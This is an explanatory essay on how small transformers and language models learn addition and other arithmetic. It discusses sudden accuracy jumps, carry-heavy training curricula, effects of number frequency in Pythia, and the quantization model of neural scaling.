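The difference between digits and whole sums matters for an estimate by Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026). Liu calculated that a network combining three neighbouring columns should reach 99.5% accuracy and so pass the contest's bar. That is about right for single digits, but the network would get only 96.4% of whole sums right and would not qualify. (The 181-parameter model that Liu trained successfully uses short convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, instead of attention.)

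### The jump in MicroAdder

MicroAdder has one layer and one attention head, and represents each token with five numbers, two for the digit and three for its position. It reads and writes numbers with the units digit first, padded to a fixed length. The two-number codes for the ten digits lie on an arc of a circle, which takes only three parameters to describe. Matching columns in the two inputs and the answer share a position code, so the design already provides much of the information the model needs to pair up the digits.

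In the first 20,000 steps of a typical run, the model reaches 50% to 70% digit accuracy but gets almost no sums exactly right. Exact-match accuracy then rises from zero to over 90% within a few thousand steps. The 57-parameter model made this jump at about step 44,000. The 67-parameter version made it at about step 46,000, according to the project's interactive page, *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition*. In longer runs, accuracy could then swing between 50% and 100% for tens of thousands of steps before settling.

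Scoring by exact match makes the jump look steeper. If errors are independent, a model with 70% digit accuracy gets only 2% of 11-digit answers exactly right. But when 90% of answers are exactly right, at least 90% of the digits must be right too, so digit accuracy has to rise by at least 20 points from its early level. If it was still at 70% or below when the jump began, this rise took only a few thousand steps, and the jump is also sharp when measured by digit accuracy.

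The early digit accuracy is close to the 55% expected of a model that adds each column but ignores carries. When Zarechnev reduced the feed-forward network, which detects carries, from two units to one, training failed at 60% digit accuracy. These results suggest that the model learns to add columns first and that the jump comes when it learns to carry. Measuring accuracy separately for digits with and without an incoming carry would test this directly. The two skills were separable in *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a set of MATLAB exercises, where a model trained on several number bases could transfer its column sums to a new base but not the threshold for carrying.

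Zarechnev calls the jump grokking and the stage before it memorisation. But if the program draws new sums at each step, this isn't grokking in the original sense, because MicroAdder has no fixed training set to fit. The model also has little room to memorise. Its 57 parameters, at 32 bits each, can store 1,824 bits, and one answer takes about 34 bits, so it could hold only about 50 answers. The flat stretch in exact match is therefore better understood as slow progress on a general rule, as in a loss plateau.

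### Training on more carries

Lee and colleagues balanced the number of carries in three-digit sums, which improved overall accuracy only slightly. For ten-digit sums, Zarechnev changed the training data much more, filling most of the early data with carry-heavy examples and then phasing them out.

| | Earlier runs | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 75 | 74 |
| Carry-heavy sums at the start | 30% | 80% |
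| When their share falls | When digit accuracy exceeds 90% | On a fixed schedule |
| Successful seeds | About 1 in 10 | 3 of 3 |

When the share of carry-heavy sums was high, the old rule for removing them created a loop. The program removed them when accuracy rose, accuracy then fell, and the program put them back. The fixed schedule avoids this by steadily reducing their share regardless of the model's accuracy.

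The improvement is probably real. If exactly one of ten earlier runs succeeded and the change made no difference, the chance that the four successes would include all three later runs is only about 1.4%. But three runs are too few to estimate the new success rate precisely. Even if it were only 37%, all three would succeed about 5% of the time.

It is also unclear which change helped, because Zarechnev raised the share of carry-heavy sums and changed the rule for removing them at the same time. The models differ slightly too, since the 75-parameter version could place its digits on an ellipse and the 74-parameter one had to use a circle. Training the same model with each change separately, over many seeds, would show how much each contributed. There is even less evidence for the smaller models, as Zarechnev's code repository, published under the name evindor, lists only one successful seed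 for 67 parameters and one for 57.

For the two smallest models, the share of carry-heavy sums fell from 80% to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. The 57-parameter model made its jump when this share was below 3%, and the 67-parameter model just after it reached zero. The return to ordinary sums might have triggered the jumps, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was falling at the same time. Shifting the schedule for carry-heavy sums while leaving the learning rate schedule unchanged would show whether the data determines when the jump comes.

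### The cliff near 800 parameters

AdderBoard's notes describe a "parameter cliff at ~800", where several researchers saw a sharp change in accuracy. Later trained models passed the test at much smaller sizes:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Some of the methods used |
|---|---|---|
| 777 | 99.69% | Shared input and output embeddings, easier sums first |
| 512 | 99.988% | Factorised weight matrices |
| 311 | 99.999% | Factorised matrices in a narrower network |
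| 122 | 99.95% | Shared embeddings, fixed rotations to mark positions |
| 62 | 100% | Digits on an arc, extensive sharing of weights |

Factorising means replacing a matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A 7×14 matrix has 98 entries, but a 7×3 matrix and a 3×14 matrix have only 63 in total. Contestants got past the cliff without changing the task, so it was a limit of particular designs and training methods.

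Reducing the parameter count can make a design easier to train, because each restriction rules out some wrong solutions. But the effect is hard to predict. Sharing one set of normalisation weights throughout the network failed in Zarechnev's 170-parameter model, which reached only 61.5%, but worked in the 74-parameter one.

Chance can also make a model size look too small to learn addition. When only one seed in ten succeeds, as with the earlier 75-parameter runs, there is a 73% chance that three seeds all fail. The leaderboard has the opposite bias, since a single lucky run can set a record. Testing for a real cliff would take many seeds at each size, as in Rosie Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

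## Arithmetic in models trained on ordinary text

AdderBoard's trained models learn only from sums. A language model's training text contains sums only occasionally, in many formats and surrounded by other text, which could change both when the model learns to add and how abruptly. Retraining a large model with more or less arithmetic is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small mixtures, language models given extra training on sums, and saved copies of open models.

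### Shakespeare with sums between the speeches

Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT on Shakespeare's plays with sums inserted between stretches of dialogue. The plays contributed 1,115,394 characters, 10,000 plain sums contributed 120,027, and 3,000 detailed scratchpads contributed 813,510. They then varied the number of examples in one format while keeping the other fixed. The model was almost perfect on the plain format when the training text included 40,000 plain sums and each question followed a few solved ones.

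The text therefore did not stop the model from learning addition. However, sums made up about 46% of the characters in the basic mixture, so this experiment can't show what happens when arithmetic is a small part of a corpus.

Mixing dialogue with sums in the training data changed how the model responded to context. If the data contained enough sums, the model answered nearly as well when a passage of text came before the question, probably because sums had often followed dialogue in training. A model trained only on sums did worse with the same kind of passage.

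When Lee and colleagues trained one model on addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and square roots together, accuracy rose from 4.6% to 14.3% on multiplication but fell from 80.0% to 72.8% on subtraction.

### Starting from a trained language model

Lee and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million weights from scratch on text and sums, and it did better than NanoGPT in both formats. A GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text did better than one that started from random weights. More weights and more prior training both helped, as one would expect, but neither comparison separates their effects in the largest models.

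Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3, Ada (the smallest), Curie and Davinci (the largest). Each model trained on 1,000 three-digit problems in a single format, repeated four times, and was then tested without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model and task | Before extra training | Plain | Reversed | Simplified scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, addition | 0.0% | 0.3% | 6.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
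| Curie, addition | 0.0% | 1.4% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 99.7% |
| Davinci, addition | 2% | 34% | 80.9% | 88.7% | 99.5% |
| Ada, subtraction | 0.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 81.5% |
| Curie, subtraction | 0.1% | 24.1% | 6% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| Davinci, subtraction | 0.1% | 84.8% | 66.0% | 15.4% | 99.5% |

All three models add almost perfectly with detailed scratchpads, but with plain sums, only the largest appears able to learn addition. Changing the format of 1,000 examples therefore removed a jump in ability with model size, which is some of the clearest evidence that such jumps can depend on data.

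NanoGPT also needed about 1,000 distinct sums with detailed scratchpads. Counting repeats, it processed roughly 3 million sums in training, while the GPT-3 models processed 4,000. Either the GPT-3 models' earlier training on text or their size must have greatly reduced the repetition they needed.

Writing the answer's digits in reverse order helped with addition but hurt Curie and Davinci on subtraction. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 has to "unlearn" the usual way of writing numbers. That can't fully explain the difference, because the model would have to unlearn the same convention for addition.

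Prior training on text doesn't help with everything. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested whether models could extend what they had learned about arithmetic to the number zero. Two language models with a billion weights, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, did no better than much smaller models. The researchers replaced all the digits and signs with new tokens because the language models already knew the old ones. The models couldn't use what they had stored about the familiar digits, so the test covers only more general benefits of pretraining.

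### Common and rare numbers

Some numbers appear far more often than others in a text corpus. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi et al., 2022) counted how often whole numbers of up to six digits appear in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text, and then gave arithmetic problems to language models trained on it. The models tended to calculate more accurately with numbers that were common in the Pile.

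*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tracked this effect through training. Its models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, were all trained on the same text in the same order. In one test, each saved copy was given four solved examples and then multiplied a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of the first numbers and the least common tenth.

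| Training step | 13,000 | 39,000 | 65,000 | 91,000 | 117,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 7.8 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion weights | 12.6 | 33.6 | 34.4 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion weights | 13.2 | 29.0 | 47.0 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 75.6 |

By the end, the largest model must have been right at least 75.6% of the time with common numbers and at most 24.4% with rare ones. Its average accuracy alone would not show that it had learned to multiply by some numbers but hardly at all by others.

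It is tempting to conclude that seeing a number more often makes a model better at using it. But the most common numbers are probably also the easiest. Multiplying by 1, 2 or 10 takes little calculation, and these numbers appear everywhere. The comparison does not adjust for this, so some of the gap may reflect difficulty. Retraining a model on text with altered number frequencies would settle the matter. (Biderman and colleagues did something similar for gender bias, by swapping pronouns in the last part of the training data.)

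Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights rarely added correctly, even at the end of training and with 16 solved examples, however common the numbers were. They were not too small to learn addition, since NanoGPT adds three-digit numbers well with only 10.6 million weights. They may have needed more sums or a more consistent format in their training data, or their capacity may have gone to predicting the rest of the text.

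How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects how it learns arithmetic. NanoGPT could add numbers that never appeared in its training data, because their digits appeared elsewhere in the data. A model that represents 57 as a single token can't use the 5 and the 7 separately, so it has to learn from the contexts where the whole number appears.

### What a model learns about numbers from text

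Fu and colleagues tested how much those contexts matter. They trained transformers on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the same model size as in their addition experiments. Each number from 0 to 999 was one token. They then checked whether a simple classifier could recover a number's last digit from the vector the model had learned for it.

The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

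$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

where $T$ is the number of possible answers. For the last digit, $T=10$, so an accuracy of 10% gives a kappa of 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. Fu and colleagues repeated the training with different kinds of information removed from the data.

| Training data or restriction | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
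| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Sequences of numbers taken from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number redrawn at random by frequency | about 0% |

In the last version, the words stay in place and each number is as common as before, but the numbers are placed at random. The learned vectors still show strong repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The frequencies of the numbers have the same periods, probably because writers favour round numbers. But the classifier can no longer tell the last digits apart. Counting how often a number appears, as Razeghi and colleagues did, therefore leaves out much of what a model can learn about it from text.

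This knowledge may help with arithmetic. Fu and colleagues further trained both the model trained on the original text and the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers, using six-digit and nine-digit addition. The first learned much faster. The arrangement of the vectors may not have caused the difference, since the second model also couldn't learn anything else that text can teach about numbers, such as which of two numbers is larger.

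During training on text, the repeating patterns and the classifier's accuracy both grew smoothly, without the late jump that the same paper found in one of its models trained only on three-digit sums. As with nine-digit sums, memorising examples would help little. However, the classifier's accuracy is an average over a thousand numbers, so the vectors of individual numbers may still have changed abruptly.

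### Stages in a model trained on worked sums

A model trained on calculations explained in words has to learn the wording as well as the arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026) trained a transformer with 86 million weights from scratch on 90,000 worked problems in Indonesian. The problems covered all four operations on numbers of up to three digits, and made up less than 5% of the possible problems. The model had to deal with questions in sentences and numbers written as words, although the training data was not ordinary text.

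The working followed GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that starts from the highest digit and corrects earlier digits when a carry appears. For 128+367, the steps are:

1. Add the hundreds: 1 + 3 = 4.
2. Add the tens: 2 + 6 = 8, which gives 48 so far.
3. Add the units: 8 + 7 = 15. Write 5 and add 1 to the 8, which gives 495.

The loss fell in three phases, each slower than the one before. Lumbantobing and Situngkir think the model was mainly learning the language of the solutions in the first phase. Accuracy rose from below 10% to about 60% in the second phase, after the steepest fall in loss. The few tokens that hold the results of calculations contribute little to the average loss, but they determine whether the answer is right.

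By the time accuracy began to rise, the model already followed the method in outline. Its predictions worsened more when the researchers blocked its attention to a step it needed for the next one than when they blocked its attention to an irrelevant step. Most of its mistakes were in the small calculations along the way, and these mistakes became less frequent throughout the middle phase.

Steady progress on these calculations could produce a rise of about the observed size, for the same reason that exact match rises faster than digit accuracy. In a hypothetical problem with ten independent steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 79% to 95% would raise accuracy on the whole problem from about 9% to 60%.

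The model learned addition and subtraction first, then multiplication, then division, and finished with over 80% accuracy on new problems. The four operations appeared equally often in the training data, so frequency can't explain the order. Multiplication and division require more steps, and division also depends on multiplication.

### How many sudden skills can give a smooth loss

The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly as the training data grows. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is possible even if the model learns every skill suddenly. They call these skills quanta. In their account, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns common skills before rare ones.

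Suppose that the share of examples that need skill $k$ is

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(a+1)}}{\zeta(a+1)},$$

where $a$ is a positive number and $\zeta(a+1)$ is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that a model learns a skill once its training set contains $\tau$ examples that need it. A set of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_k$ of these, so the last skill that the model learns is the one for which $Dp_n=\tau$:

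$$n=\left(\frac{D}{\tau\,\zeta(a+1)}\right)^{1/(a+1)}.$$

If each missing skill adds the same amount $h$ to the loss on the examples that need it, the loss above its lowest possible value $L_\infty$ is

$$L-L_\infty=h\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{h}{a\,\zeta(a+1)}\,n^{-a}.$$

Since $n$ grows as $D^{1/(a+1)}$, the excess loss falls as

$$L-L_\infty\propto D^{-a/(a+1)}.$$

For example, with $a=1$ and $\tau=100$:

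| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples that need the rarest learned skill | Examples that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 10 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 1.6 million | 100 | 0.006% | 0.6% |
| 164 million | 1,000 | 0.00006% | 0.06% |

With a hundred times as much data, a model learns ten times as many skills, and its excess loss falls to about a tenth. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the excess loss by only about 1%, which is too little to notice on an ordinary graph, but on the examples that need this skill, the whole improvement happens at once.

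If addition were a single skill in this model, when it appeared would depend on how common sums were in the training text. Doubling the share of sums would halve the amount of text needed to learn addition. The training data would then explain when the skill appears, but its suddenness would come from the assumption that the model learns each skill all at once.

### Testing the assumptions

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data that met its assumptions. The data mixed 500 tasks. In each task, the network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of 1s. Task frequencies followed the formula with $a=0.4$. Simple networks learned individual tasks abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

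The formula predicts an exponent of 0.29 for training steps, but the measured exponent was 0.45 because the networks learned rare tasks faster than expected. The time to learn a task grew as $p^{-0.81}$ instead of $p^{-1}$.

Language models are harder to fit. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, the excess loss should fall with model size $N$ as $N^{-a}$. Michaud and colleagues found an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, after leaving out the largest of the seven, which didn't fit the trend. The exponent for training steps should then be 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077, but they measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. The prediction is therefore too high here, whereas it was too low for the artificial task. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports that the quantisation model usually underestimates this exponent, and that the exponents for model size and training steps would be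 equal in a model where skills are learned strictly one after another.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for individual skills in a small Pythia model. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how the loss on each would change the model's weights, expecting tokens that need the same skill to change the weights in similar ways. Many of the groups made sense, including one of numbers that continued a sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2. On the artificial data, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The rough agreement for language therefore supports the prediction only weakly.

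The greatest weakness, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that a network learns everything in separate pieces. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They can explain this by saying that most tokens need many skills, but that explanation would fit almost any smooth curve. They also trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops might be due to chance.

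Arithmetic experiments contradict some of the simpler assumptions directly:

- The number of examples needed for a skill is not fixed. NanoGPT needed about four times as many reversed sums as detailed scratchpads to learn three-digit addition.
- Skills do not always arrive in order of frequency. Charton's base-30 model learned to recognise divisibility by 25 before divisibility by 8, which was more common.
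- Repetition can matter. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the quantisation model by assuming that repeated passes over a corpus create no new rare skills. In Charton and Kempe's multiplication task, though, models succeeded with repeated examples and failed with the same number of new ones.

It is also hard to say what counts as one skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) trained a small model on addition and again found a separate loss curve for each digit of the answer. Carrying had no separate curve because its effect was mixed with that of ordinary column addition. It became visible only when the researchers split each change in loss according to the directions in which the weights were moving. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points out that a sudden change on a whole task may also reflect several partial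 abilities that the network acquired at the same time.

Changes outside arithmetic can also be invisible in the loss. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a character-level model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare. At a distinct point in training, it went from writing fragments to writing real words, with no visible change in the loss. Part of this abruptness may come from the scoring, as with exact match, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is correct.

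### When arithmetic arrives during pretraining

Saved copies of the Pythia models show roughly when in training arithmetic appears. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024) tested copies of the 12-billion-weight model on problems sorted by American school standards. After 28,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model did best on addition and subtraction within 5. After 57,000 steps, or about 120 billion tokens, it got 37% of these right and did about as well on simple word problems with numbers up to 20. Around the middle of training, it began to solve problems with squares and cubes.

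After training on so much text, the model answered only 37% of sums as easy as 2+3 correctly, a very slow start compared with NanoGPT. Some of the early failures had little to do with arithmetic, because the model often repeated the question instead of answering it. A sudden improvement on such a test could therefore mean that the model had learned to answer questions rather than to add. Similarly, the runs with Qwen models differed mainly in whether they gave a valid answer.

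*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and found that the trained model does arithmetic with a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, instead of with one general procedure. Some of these neurons were already present in an early checkpoint, and the share present rose gradually over training. Switching them off greatly reduced accuracy at every stage, so the model did not seem to start with a different method and replace it later.

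This differs from the modular addition network, which memorised its training pairs before it came to rely on a general circuit. A model that uses many small rules can learn them one at a time, so its overall accuracy can rise gradually even if it learns each rule suddenly. In the multiplication test, the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers also widened over most of training.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes work suggesting that a model's loss on its training text predicts its abilities better than its size does. The quantisation model, in which loss depends on how many skills a model has learned, would explain this. But the relationship should hold only for models trained on similar text. Two models could reach the same average loss on corpora with very different amounts of arithmetic, and one might add much better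 than the other.

The evidence suggests that arithmetic improves gradually during ordinary pretraining, but the measurements are coarse. The model copies in the multiplication table are 26,000 steps apart, or about 55 billion tokens, and each score covers many problems. By tracking single prompts on other tasks, Baherwani and colleagues found jumps between copies only 1,000 steps apart. Tracking the probability of the right answer to individual arithmetic problems in the same way would show whether the gradual curves for arithmetic also consist of many small jumps.
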